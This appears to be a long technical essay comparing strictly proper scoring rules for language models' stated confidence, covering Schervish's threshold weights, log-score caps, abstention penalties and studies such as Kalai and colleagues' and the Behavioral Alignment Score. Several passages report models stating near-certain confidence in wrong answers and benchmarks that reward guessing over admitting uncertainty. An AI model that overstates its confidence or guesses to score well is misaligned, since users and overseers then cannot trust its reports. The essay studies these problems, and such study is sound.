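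Wanting a model to report its confidence honestly justifies grading it with a strictly proper rule, even if veritism does not, but gives no reason to prefer the Brier score to the log or spherical score.

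## How do the strictly proper rules differ from one another?

The Brier, log and spherical scores all reward an honest report, but they assign different losses to a report that misses the probability p, so they can rank the same two models differently. By Schervish's theorem, we can read every strictly proper rule as a weighted average of the losses from decisions that someone makes using the stated confidence. The rules differ only in how much weight they give each decision.

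### From one decision to a scoring rule

Levinstein's (2017) *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* builds up the theorem from a choice about an umbrella. Alice loses 1 if she carries it in the rain, 2 if she carries it on a dry day, 4 if she gets wet without it, and nothing if she leaves it at home on a dry day. If her credence in rain is x, her expected loss is 2 − x if she carries the umbrella and 4x if she leaves it. She should carry it when x is above the decision's threshold of 2/5.

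If it rains, leaving the umbrella leaves her 3 worse off than carrying it. If it stays dry, carrying it leaves her 2 worse off than leaving it. Dividing both by their sum gives 3/5 and 2/5. If we ignore the size of the stakes, any choice about whether to act on a claim has this form. Acting on a false claim loses t, and failing to act on a true one loses 1 − t, where t is the threshold. A developer who checks a model's answers unless the stated confidence is above 0.9 is treating a missed wrong answer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary check of a right one.

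A single threshold t gives a crude scoring rule. The loss depends only on which side of t the stated confidence falls, so 0.91 and 0.99 score the same when t is 0.9. This rule is proper but not strictly proper. When t is one half, its losses are half those of the rule from the first section that depends only on which side of one half the confidence is on.

Now suppose the developer doesn't know which threshold she will face, and gives each one a weight m(t). If the answer is correct, a stated confidence of q leads her to the wrong choice at every threshold above q, because she fails to use a good answer, and each of these failures costs 1 − t. If the answer is wrong, she makes the wrong choice at every threshold below q, and each costs t. Adding up the weighted losses gives the two halves of a scoring rule:

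S(q, 1) = ∫ from q to 1 of (1 − t) m(t) dt

S(q, 0) = ∫ from 0 to q of t m(t) dt

If m(t) is 2 everywhere, these integrals equal (1 − q)² and q², which is the Brier score. If m(t) is 1/(t(1 − t)), the factors cancel, and the integrals of 1/t and 1/(1 − t) give −ln q and −ln(1 − q), which is the log score. The spherical score comes from m(t) = (t² + (1 − t)²)^(−3/2).

The same picture shows why rules built this way are proper. Suppose a model has a 0.7 probability of being right but states 0.9. The false report changes the developer's choice only at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, where she uses the answer but should not. At a threshold t in that range, using the answer has an expected loss of 0.3t and not using it has one of 0.7(1 − t). The difference is t − 0.7, which is positive throughout the range. Since a misreport never lowers the expected loss at any threshold, it can't lower the average.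 With the Brier weight of 2, the total increase is 0.04, the gap between the expected losses of 0.25 and 0.21 in the earlier table. If every interval of thresholds has positive weight, every misreport raises the expected loss, and the rule is strictly proper.

*Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* gives a short proof of the other direction, that every smooth strictly proper rule has such a weight function. Under such a rule, an honest report minimises expected loss, so the slope of the expected loss is zero there. At a probability of t, this gives t·S′(t, 1) + (1 − t)·S′(t, 0) = 0, where S′(t, 1) and S′(t, 0) are the slopes of the loss on right and wrong answers as the report changes. Rearranging, S′(t, 0)/t equals −S′(t, 1)/(1 − t), and m(t) is this common value. A rule's weight at t is therefore the slope of its loss on wrong answers divided by t, which for the Brier score is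 2t/t = 2.

*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) presented the result as part of a method for comparing forecasters. The method includes all proper scoring rules and all simple two-option decisions as special cases.

### Which decisions count most

The table shows the threshold weights for the three rules. All three are symmetric about one half, so each rule gives 0.1 and 0.9 the same weight. Only the shape of each column matters, because doubling all the weights in a column would double every loss under that rule and leave every ranking unchanged.

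| Threshold t | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2.83 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 4.76 | 2.26 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 11.1 | 1.35 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 101 | 1.03 |
| 0.999 | 2 | 1,001 | 1.00 |

The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Levinstein describes a bet for which this is exactly the right score, in which a ticket pays $2 if a claim is true and the seller draws its price at random between $0 and $2. The spherical score gives more weight to thresholds near 0.5, where the decision depends roughly on whether the claim is more likely true than false. It puts about 63% of its weight between 0.25 and 0.75, compared with 50% for the Brier score. It puts about 12% below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% for the Brier score.

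The log score puts most weight on thresholds close to 0 and 1. These thresholds apply to decisions in which one kind of mistake is far worse than the other, such as whether to let a model's answer trigger an irreversible action. Levinstein's example is whether his house will burn down next year. Small differences near 0 matter to him here, because he would pay a good deal for insurance if his credence were 0.01 but not if it were 0.0001. He adds that even in this case the log score is only roughly right, because its weights keep rising all the way to 0, while he would act the same way on one chance in a million as on one in ten million. For rain, he thinks the spherical score is a good approximation, because his choices about umbrellas and picnics depend on whether rain is more likely than not.

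### When the rules rank two models differently

Suppose two models each answer 97 of 100 questions correctly. One always gives a confidence of 99.9%, and the other always gives 90%. Both are miscalibrated, since the calibrated confidence is 97%.

| Average loss, 97 of 100 correct | Always 99.9% | Always 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Spherical | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| Log | 0.208 | 0.171 |

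Suppose two models are each right 97% of the time, but one always states 99.9% confidence and the other always states 90%. The overconfident model has the better Brier and spherical scores, and the underconfident one has the better log score. The difference comes from how a developer would use the models if she accepted only answers whose stated confidence is above some threshold. If her threshold is between 0.9 and 0.999, she uses all of the overconfident model's answers and none of the underconfident model's. Using all of them is the better policy if the threshold is below 0.97, and using none is better if it is above. Outside the range from 0.9 to 0.999, she treats the two models the same way.

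The 99.9% model leads to better decisions at thresholds from 0.9 to 0.97, and the 90% model at thresholds from 0.97 to 0.999. Under equal weights, the overconfident 99.9% model scores better because the first range is more than twice as wide. It gains 0.0049 there and loses 0.0008 in the second range. With the log weights it gains 0.037 and loses 0.073, so the 90% model scores better. Both rankings are valid, because the better model depends on the threshold. A developer who automates at 95% confidence should choose the 99.9% model, and one who automates at 99% should choose the 90% model.

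A single answer can reverse the log ranking. If both models had been right 98 times, the log losses would have been 0.139 for the 99.9% model and 0.149 for the 90% model, and all three rules would have agreed. The 99.9% model has the better Brier score whenever both models are right more than 94.95% of the time, but it has the better log score only above 97.8%. A test of 100 questions is too small to tell these two accuracies apart reliably. The grading errors that Sánchez found would also distort the log score more than the other two, because a correct answer given at 98% confidence but marked wrong adds 3.9 to the log total instead of 0.02.

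Strictly proper rules can produce different rankings even when everyone is well calibrated. In Levinstein's example, Alice gives her baseball team an even chance of winning tonight. She can look up who is pitching, which will move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or try a source that has a 20% chance of revealing the result and otherwise tells her nothing. Her expected Brier loss is lower if she looks up the pitcher (0.1875 versus 0.2), but her expected log loss is lower if she tries the other source (about 0.55 versus 0.56). Looking up the pitcher helps with decisions that have middling thresholds, while the other source helps with decisions that have extreme thresholds, where she would act only if nearly certain. The same figures would apply to two well-calibrated models that are each right half the time, if one always stated 75% or 25% and the other stated 50% on 80% of its answers and 0%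 or 100% on the rest.

Sometimes the choice of rule doesn't matter. If Alice completely trusts both Carol, who will give her a probability of 0.8 or 0.2, and Bob, who will give her 0.6 or 0.4, she should expect Carol to be more accurate under every strictly proper rule. A poll of 5,000 voters is more valuable than an equally well-run poll of 50, whatever decisions depend on it.

Whether the choice of rule makes a difference in practice depends partly on which rules researchers compare. Merkle and Steyvers note in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* that studies often find the choice matters little, but that these studies usually compare only a few popular rules. When Merkle and Steyvers applied a wider family of strictly proper rules to forecasts of world events, the conclusions varied greatly from rule to rule.

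### The infinite penalty

A wrong answer at 100% confidence has an infinite log loss, because the log score's weights rise so steeply for thresholds near 1 that the losses from acting wrongly at those thresholds add up without limit. One such answer makes a model's average over the whole test infinite. This happens easily with language models, because prompts such as the one in *ConfidenceBench* offer 100 as an ordinary reply.

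The usual remedy is to cap the confidence, for example by treating 100% as 99%. The loss on a wrong answer is then finite but depends on the cap. It is 4.6 with a cap of 99%, 6.9 with 99.9%, and 9.2 with 99.99%, and each additional nine in the cap adds another 2.3. A model that claims 100% on every question and gets 97 of 100 right can be compared with the model that always says 90%.

| Cap | Log loss, always claims 100% | Log loss, always 90% |
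|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.148 | 0.171 |
| 99.9% | 0.208 | 0.171 |
| 99.99% | 0.276 | 0.171 |
| None | infinite | 0.171 |

The model that always claims certainty scores better than the other model with a cap of 99% and worse with a cap of 99.9%. A cap also removes all weight from the thresholds above it, so the rule is no longer strictly proper there. With a cap of 99%, a model that honestly reports 99.2% gets the same loss as if it had claimed 100%. Anyone who reports a log score therefore needs to report the cap too.

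In the 2026 version of *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues use a capped log rule to give models practice in judging their own confidence. A model plays 50 rounds of a game with four-option questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In each round it picks an answer, states a confidence between 25% and 99%, and learns its score. The researchers then put a record of the game in front of each new question and ask the model to think step by step.

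Under the log rule, a correct answer earns 30·log₂(4c) points and a wrong one earns 30·log₂(4(1 − c)/3), where c is the stated confidence. Both scores are zero at 25%, the confidence that matches blind guessing. At 90%, the model gains 55 points if it is right and loses 87 if it is wrong. At 99%, it gains 60 or loses 187. If confidence were capped at 99.9%, the largest gain would still be 60, but the largest loss would be 287. The choice of cap therefore affects how bad the worst scores look. Fang and colleagues chose the log rule partly because large losses gave overconfident models a clearer signal.

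Across four models and three benchmarks, the average expected calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.130. Most of the drop came from thinking step by step, which alone reduced the error to 0.166, compared with 0.279 for the record of the game alone.

Fang and colleagues also tested whether the choice of rule mattered by comparing the log rule with a "symmetric linear" one, which awards c − 1/4 for a correct answer and deducts the same amount for a wrong one. They describe both as strictly proper, but the linear rule is the absolute score with a different zero point, and it is not even proper. Its expected score is (2p − 1)(c − 1/4), which rises with c whenever p is above one half. A model with a 0.7 chance of being right scores 0.18 points on average if it states 70% confidence and 0.30 if it states 99%.

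The log rule did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, but the average gaps were only 0.011 in calibration error and 0.007 in Brier score, within the variation between runs. Fang and colleagues conclude that any proper rule will do, but a better explanation is that the models hardly responded to the score's incentives, since a rule that rewards overclaiming worked almost as well. The models could have learned everything they needed from the rest of the record, which listed the right answers, the model's running accuracy and average confidence, and whether it was overconfident.

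### Does the log score have a special claim?

One reason philosophers have put so much effort into arguing for a particular rule is an objection to the accuracy argument for the laws of probability, which Levinstein attributes to Aaron Bronfman and Richard Pettigrew. The objection is that the credences that score better than an incoherent person's in every possible case may differ from rule to rule. If several rules are legitimate, there may be no alternative that is better under all of them, so it is less clear why the person should change their credences. Levinstein doubts that the objection succeeds.

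The main argument for the log score is locality, the idea that a score should depend only on the probability a person gave to what happened. Douven, in *Scoring in Context*, illustrates it with an election for university president between Ashley, Bertrand and Charlotte. David gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and Frank gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Charlotte wins. Both gave her 0.4, so both get a log loss of 0.92. Frank's Brier loss is lower, at 0.18 against David's 0.21, because he spread the rest of his probability evenly between the losers. Defenders of the log score question whether that should count in his favour. With three or more outcomes, the log score is the only strictly proper rule unaffected by how the remaining probability is spread.

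They make the related complaint that a forecast can give the truth a higher probability than another forecast does and still get a worse Brier score. Suppose a third colleague had given Charlotte 0.45 and Bertrand 0.55. This forecast gives the winner more probability than Frank's does, but its Brier loss is 0.20, which is higher than Frank's.

Locality is less obviously desirable if credences are for making decisions. Before the election, David would have paid up to 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Bertrand won, while Frank would have paid only 30. Bertrand lost, so David's higher credence in him could have cost David money, which is some reason to penalize it.

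Locality does not distinguish between the rules when a model states one number per answer. There are only two outcomes, correct and wrong, and the probability of one fixes the probability of the other. The Brier and spherical losses therefore depend only on the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, as the logarithmic loss does, and a higher probability always means a lower loss. Locality matters only if the model has to spread its confidence over several options, such as all four answers to a multiple-choice question.

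### Does the Brier score have a special claim?

The economist Reinhard Selten gave the best-known argument for the Brier score. As Douven summarises it, Selten shows that only the Brier score and its rescaled versions meet four conditions. Reordering the possible outcomes must not change the score. Adding an outcome with zero probability must not change it either. The rule must be strictly proper. Finally, if we score one set of probabilities on the assumption that another set is correct, swapping the two must not change the result.

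The log score fails this last condition, symmetry. Suppose the true probability is 0.9 and a model states 0.999. Its expected log loss is 0.37 higher than if it had stated 0.9. If the true probability is 0.999 and the model states 0.9, the excess is 0.10. Under the Brier score, the excess is the squared difference between the two probabilities, about 0.01 in both cases. Selten also objected that the log score is too sensitive to small differences between probabilities in some situations and not sensitive enough in others.

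It is hard to see why claiming 99.9% confidence when the truth is 90% should count the same as claiming 90% when the truth is 99.9%, since a model's accuracy and its stated confidence play different roles. Someone who acts on the first claim may take a risk she would never have accepted, whereas someone who hears the second wastes some time on checking. Whether the first mistake is worse depends on what she is using the answers for.

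The threshold weights m(t) show what symmetry requires for a single stated confidence. If a model whose true probability is p reports a higher number q, its expected score worsens by the sum of (t − p)m(t) over the thresholds between them. If we swap p and q, it worsens by the sum of (q − t)m(t) over the same thresholds. These sums are equal for every pair of numbers only if m(t) is constant. So in this setting, requiring symmetry is the same as requiring equal weights on all thresholds, and gives no separate reason for choosing them.

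### Choosing a rule by its use

Levinstein thinks no single rule is best for everyone. On his account, the weight m(t) is how likely a person thinks she is to face a decision with threshold t, multiplied by how much she expects to be at stake if she does. Suppose Alice thinks she is equally likely to face a decision with a threshold of 1/2 or one with a threshold of 2/3, and the stakes are fifteen times as high in the second. Then being on the right side of 2/3 should count fifteen times as much in her score as being on the right side of 1/2.

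This determines which rule to use, which locality and symmetry do not. But few people could write down their weights, and the readers of a public benchmark have quite different ones. A developer with a particular product in mind can work out her weights more easily. If she plans to use answers with confidence above 0.9, pass those between 0.5 and 0.9 to a stronger model and discard the rest, she has two thresholds and can estimate how bad a mistake would be at each. Rules that put extra weight on serious errors follow from the same idea.

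Levinstein also uses the theorem to argue for strict propriety itself. He assumes that a practically rational person has coherent credences and maximises expected utility, since otherwise a bookmaker could sell her a set of bets that lose money whatever happens. She values her credences for the decisions they will help her make. As long as she thinks a decision at every threshold is possible, however unlikely, her weights are positive everywhere and the rule she uses to evaluate her credences is strictly proper. He agrees with the veritists that accuracy is the only epistemic good, but thinks its value comes from practical success. The argument therefore gives a reason for strict propriety that accuracy alone did not, but a veritist who wants to keep practical value out of epistemology can't use it.

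Daoust and Côté-Bouchard accept that the argument covers many situations but deny that it covers all of them. In their first counterexample, Alice is very ill and will probably die, but she would feel much better if she believed that she would survive. An inaccurate credence would benefit her, and the benefit does not depend on any decision with a threshold. Levinstein had set such cases aside by assuming that people place no direct value on their beliefs. That is a fair simplification, but it limits the argument to credences as guides to action and leaves out the other things a belief can do for someone.

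Their second counterexample is a pointless truth, such as whether the number of giant sequoias in Muir Woods is even. If nothing will ever depend on the answer, the weight is zero at every threshold and the theorem no longer yields a strictly proper rule. The natural objection is that we never know what will turn out to be useful. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard answer with a person who has jumped from a plane over Antarctica without a parachute, has taken a deadly poison, can't communicate with anyone and doesn't care about sequoias. This person can be certain that the number of sequoias is of no use to him. They add that many Bayesians assign a credence of 1 to a person's evidence, which could include the fact that a truth is pointless. Anyone who defends the objection would have to show that such certainty is never rational.

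They are probably right that it sometimes is, but the counterexample shows little. If every weight is zero, every credence gets a loss of zero, and the theorem provides no ranking. It doesn't support the cubic rule or any other improper rule that veritists want to exclude.

A more ordinary case is a stronger objection to the argument. Suppose a company's product sends every answer below 80% confidence to a human reviewer and uses the confidence for nothing else. All the weight is then at 0.8, and the company has no practical reason to care whether the model says 85% or 99%. Strict propriety would still be useful if the company might one day move the threshold, which is the reply from uncertainty in a more plausible setting. That reply is even stronger for a public benchmark, because its readers will use the models at thresholds that its makers can't foresee.

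### Guesses instead of bets

In a derivation described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gabrielle Kerbel replaces practical decisions with guesses, building on a suggestion by the philosopher Sophie Horowitz. Suppose someone must guess either that a claim is true or that a coin will land heads, and she knows the coin's chance of heads is x. She should guess the claim if her credence in it is above x, and the coin if it is below x. A true guess scores 1 and a false one scores 0. Her credence's score is the average of these scores over coins of every bias from 0 to 1, with all biases equally likely. Kerbel shows that this rule is strictly proper.

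Her average loss is half the Brier score, apart from a constant that she cannot avoid when the claim is false. Suppose the claim is true and her credence is q. For every coin whose bias x is below q, she guesses that the claim is true, and she is right. For the others she guesses heads and is wrong with probability 1 − x, so her average loss is the integral of 1 − x from q to 1, which is (1 − q)²/2. If the claim is false, she is also wrong for every coin below q, so her average loss is q + (1 − q)²/2, which equals 1/2 + q²/2. The 1/2 is unavoidable because even someone who knew the claim was false would guess heads every time and be wrong half the time on average. Without it, her loss is q²/2.

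This approach appeals to a veritist because it scores a credence by how often it leads to true guesses, without depending on money, umbrellas or comfort. But the bias of the coin plays the same role as the threshold in Levinstein's account, and the procedure gives the Brier score because it treats all biases as equally likely. If coins with a bias near one half were more common, in proportion to the spherical weights, the same procedure would give half the spherical score. No mixture of coins would give the log score, because a single guess can never lose more than 1.

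## What if the model may decline to answer, or one kind of error costs more?

So far the model has always answered, and someone else has decided whether to use the answer. A benchmark can also give that decision to the model by accepting "I don't know" and deducting marks for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 mark, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) marks, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is above t.

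At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 marks. If a model has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 marks, so it should answer. With a 70% chance, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 marks, so it should decline.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected mark, p = 0.6 | Expected mark, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
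| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

### Stating the penalty in the question

Most benchmarks use the marking in the top row, where guessing never lowers the score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They think this reward for guessing helps explain why models still hallucinate (state plausible falsehoods with confidence) after training meant to stop it.

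They propose adding an instruction that states the threshold and the marks to the questions in existing benchmarks. It begins "Answer only if you are > t confident", and they suggest values of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 for t. The preprint lists the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.

Penalties for wrong answers are old, and several national exams in India and the United States use or have used them. The proposal's new steps are to tell the model the penalty and to do so in mainstream benchmarks, since few developers report results on specialised hallucination tests. If the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious to make a model, and no model will be best for every penalty unless it is always right. If the question states the penalty, one model can adjust its caution and might be best at every threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this adjustment behavioural calibration.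 An auditor can test for it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a number.

The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), calls such questions "open rubric" and tests them with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers compared each model's ordinary answers with a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Without a stated penalty, the method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer judging by that usual headline figure would have rejected it. With stated penalties of 1, 3 and 9, the method scored better than ordinary answers for all four models.

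It also won with a stated penalty of zero, but there the researchers changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining. The test also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from telling the models about the penalty, because a hidden penalty would still have favoured a method that makes fewer errors. The clearest result is that all four models' ordinary answers scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so the models would have done better by declining every question.

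The 2026 version also discusses a recent "net score", which gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. This scoring corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. Kalai and colleagues prefer it to plain accuracy but say that 0.5 is not always the right threshold, and they suggest stating the scoring rule in the prompt.

### Can models decline when they should?

The proposal works as intended only if a model uses its uncertainty to decide sensibly when to decline. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty without telling models the threshold it implied. It reports that the models earned fewer marks than they could have by following their own stated confidence.

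Even when a model's refusals match its confidence, both may be poor indicators of whether its answers are correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) had models answer questions and then gave them the chance to decline. In models that do not reason at length before answering, stated confidence predicted which questions they would decline much better than it predicted which answers were correct. A calibrated measure based on token probabilities predicted refusals and correctness about equally well.

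Training on stated penalties didn't help in one early attempt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, picked a random threshold for each training question, gave it to a model with 4 billion parameters in the wording Kalai and colleagues had proposed, and used the matching marks as the reward. The model's refusals hardly depended on the threshold in the prompt. It declined too often even at a threshold of zero, where a wrong answer loses no marks. The experiment was preliminary and the model was small, so the result is weak evidence about what larger models could learn.

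### Averaging the marks over thresholds

Wu, Liu and colleagues then had the model state a confidence q with each answer, and used a simple rule to withhold the answer whenever q was below the threshold t. For training, they averaged the marks over all thresholds. This is Schervish's construction again, with declining as the alternative to acting on the answer.

They first rescaled the marks so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and declining earns 2t − 1. For any single threshold t, the rescaling doesn't change when the model should answer, because the expected mark for answering, 2p − 1, is higher than 2t − 1 exactly when p is above t.

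Suppose all thresholds are equally likely and the answer is right. The rule gives the answer at every threshold below q, which contributes q to the average. It declines at every threshold above q, and the integral of 2t − 1 from q to 1 adds q − q². The total is 2q − q². If the answer is wrong, the first part is −q instead, and the total is −q². Since 2q − q² equals 1 − (1 − q)², the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss.

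If the density of thresholds is instead proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), so that most thresholds are close to 0 or 1, the average is a rescaled log score plus a constant. Wu, Liu and colleagues cut this density off near 0 and 1 to keep the reward finite.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The fourth column is again calculated from answer accuracy, a.

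| | Answer accuracy | Brier loss | Loss from always stating a | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 29.1% | 0.599 | 0.206 | 2.316 |
| Trained on right or wrong only | 36.1% | 0.518 | 0.231 | 1.873 |
| Trained on the Brier-like reward | 39.5% | 0.161 | 0.239 | 0.527 |
| Trained on the log-like reward | 36.4% | 0.179 | 0.232 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5, prompted only | 68.0% | 0.208 | 0.218 | 0.719 |

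The Brier-like reward greatly improved the model's stated confidence without lowering its answer accuracy. After training, the small model was right far less often than GPT-5, but its confidences were a much better guide to which answers were right. GPT-5's confidences were barely better than giving the same confidence for every answer. The comparison favours the small model, though, because it had trained on mathematics with this reward and GPT-5 only received a prompt.

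Oddly, the model trained on the log-like reward had a worse log loss than the one trained on the Brier-like reward. Wu, Liu and colleagues trained the log-like version with a different algorithm because it was more stable, so the difference may not come from the reward. The log-like version did better on another measure, the logarithm of how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when answers are withheld based on confidence. It scored 1.097, compared with 0.802 for the Brier-like version and 0.084 for the untrained model.

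Ordinary training also produces a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the reward. Using the critic's prediction as the confidence did even better on the same problems, with a Brier loss of 0.141.

Wu, Liu and colleagues also claim that the model learned a general skill, because training only on mathematics improved its confidences on SimpleQA's factual questions. Its Brier loss on them fell from 0.762 to 0.341, compared with 0.525 for the critic. But the model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so always stating a confidence of 5.8% would have given a loss of about 0.05. Some of the improvement carried over from mathematics, but the model was still badly overconfident about facts.

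### The Behavioral Alignment Score

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) defines a score for evaluation, the Behavioral Alignment Score, which uses the same marks without the rescaling. It averages them over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each. A right answer earns q, because a user with a threshold below q accepts it and gains 1. A wrong answer earns q + ln(1 − q), which is minus the integral of t/(1 − t) from 0 to q.

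A user who declined every answer would score 0. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.90 and a wrong one −1.40. At 99%, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one −3.62. The expected score is q + (1 − p)ln(1 − q). Its slope, 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only when q equals p, so the score is strictly proper.

Both groups gave every threshold equal weight but got different scoring rules because they scaled the marks differently. Wu, Liu and colleagues keep the gap between a right and a wrong answer at 2 marks for every threshold, which leads to a Brier-like score. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues keep the value of a right answer at 1 mark, so the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1, and the resulting score also has an unlimited penalty. Equal weights on these marks correspond to a threshold weight m(t) of 1/(1 − t), while the Brier score has m(t) =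 2. Treating all thresholds as equally likely therefore determines a scoring rule only after someone decides what stays constant between users.

The Behavioral Alignment Score keeps the half of the log score that punishes overconfidence heavily and drops the half that punishes underconfidence. The log score's weight is 1/(t(1 − t)), which equals 1/(1 − t) + 1/t. The first term is the weight of the Behavioral Alignment Score, and the second is its mirror image. If we turn the Behavioral Alignment Score into a loss, by subtracting it from 1 for a right answer and from 0 for a wrong one, log loss is the sum of that loss and its mirror image.

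Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues illustrate this with two models that each give one right and one wrong answer. One states 99.9% confidence both times, and the other states 0.1%. Both have a log loss of 3.45 and a Brier loss of 0.50, but the overconfident model has a Behavioral Alignment Score of −2.45, while the underconfident one scores just above 0. Under this score, the second model counts as nearly useless but harmless, since almost every user would ignore its answers.

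### What the score found

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues asked twelve models to answer questions from AIME (competition mathematics), MedQA (medicine) and SimpleQA, and to state their confidence. All twelve scored above zero on MedQA (0.39 to 0.76) and below zero on SimpleQA (−0.48 to −3.86), so on SimpleQA a user would have done better, on average over the thresholds, to ignore them. On AIME, GPT-4o was right 11.7% of the time and scored −5.06. A small Mistral model was right only 5% of the time but scored higher, at −1.68, because it was less confident in its mistakes.

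Many of these models are old, and newer ones may do better. But Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5 and three other models got negative marks on SimpleQA, which suggests that the problem lasted at least into late 2025. Their test scored the models' decisions, however, rather than their stated confidence.

The score can separate models that look alike on other measures. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and a mid-sized Mistral model had almost the same expected calibration error, about 68%, but Llama scored −2.97 and the Mistral model −1.26. Llama scored lower because it stated near-certain confidence in more of its wrong answers. Log loss would usually have led to the same conclusion. It correlated closely with the new score across the models and tests because these models were rarely underconfident, so the half of the log score that the new score omits had little effect.

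Like the log score, the new score needs a cap on confidence. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues set it at 99.99%. A wrong answer at that confidence scores −8.21, which cancels about eight right answers given with the same confidence. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses the score to evaluate AI agents, attributes the large negative scores of its comparison methods to wrong answers given with near-certainty.

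When the prompt asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each, Llama's SimpleQA score rose from −2.97 to −0.25. Adjusting its confidences with a curve fitted to 1,000 other questions raised the score to 0.02. But a model with Llama's answer accuracy of 19.4% would get about 0.02 by stating 19.4% every time. The adjustment removed the overconfidence, but the adjusted confidences barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

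### A cautious rule that is still proper

The Behavioral Alignment Score is one answer to the claim that some professions need an improper rule. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard suggested marking doctors cautiously, with the cubic rule, because they considered a wrong answer worse than a missing one. The cubic rule does not express that difference. It gives the same loss, 0.729, to a credence of 0.9 in a falsehood and a credence of 0.1 in a truth. It is cautious only in that it rewards people for moving their credences towards one half.

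A strictly proper rule can treat the two errors differently, and it need not have an infinite penalty. We can do this by giving more weight to high thresholds, for example with m(t) = 6t. A decision with a threshold of 0.9 then counts nine times as much as one with a threshold of 0.1. Putting this weight into the two integrals gives the losses:

S(q, 1) = ∫ from q to 1 of 6t(1 − t) dt = 1 − 3q² + 2q³

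S(q, 0) = ∫ from 0 to q of 6t² dt = 2q³

A wrong answer at 90% confidence loses 1.46, while a right answer at 10% loses 0.97. The table compares this rule with the others and restates the Behavioral Alignment Score as a loss. The rules use different scales, so losses are comparable only within a row.

| Loss | Wrong at 90% | Right at 10% | Wrong at 99% | Right at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
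| Log | 2.30 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Behavioral Alignment Score, as a loss | 1.40 | 0.90 | 3.62 | 0.99 |
| Weight 6t | 1.46 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 1.00 |

Honest reporting still minimises expected loss. If the probability of being right is p and the stated confidence is q, the expected loss is p − 3pq² + 2q³. Its slope is 6q(q − p), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. At p = 0.7, an honest doctor has an expected loss of 0.357. If she lowers her stated confidence to 0.604, the report that minimises expected loss under the cubic rule, her expected loss here is 0.375. Exaggerating is worse than understating by the same amount. Compared with an honest report, stating 0.9 raises the expected loss by 0.100, and stating 0.5 raises it by 0.068.

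This meets the concern about doctors without asking them to misreport their credences, so caution does not require an improper rule. This won't satisfy someone who wants doctors to have credences closer to one half than their evidence supports, but they need a different argument from the one about wrong answers.

One drawback of an asymmetric rule is that, unlike the Brier score, it can score the same opinion differently depending on how we phrase the claim. Suppose a doctor is 90% sure that a tumour is benign, but it is malignant. She loses 1.46 if we score her credence of 0.9 in "the tumour is benign", but only 0.97 if we score her credence of 0.1 in "the tumour is malignant". A philosopher who wants to measure the accuracy of a whole state of belief may find this arbitrary. It matters less for a language model's stated confidence, because the claim is always "this answer is correct" and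 the weights are meant to penalize acting on that claim when it is false.

### Whose costs?

The weight 6t is only an example, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer it to t² or the weights of the log score. OpenAI's guidelines for its models, as Kalai and colleagues describe them, rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Every threshold strictly between 0 and 1 gives that ranking, so the ranking doesn't determine how large the penalty should be.

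Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty for an error would reflect its real harm, which varies with the question. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. They consider it impractical to estimate this harm for each question and user, and argue that even arbitrary thresholds allow fair grading if the question states them. Stated thresholds work well for testing whether models can adjust to them, but they don't tell a developer what threshold to use in a product.

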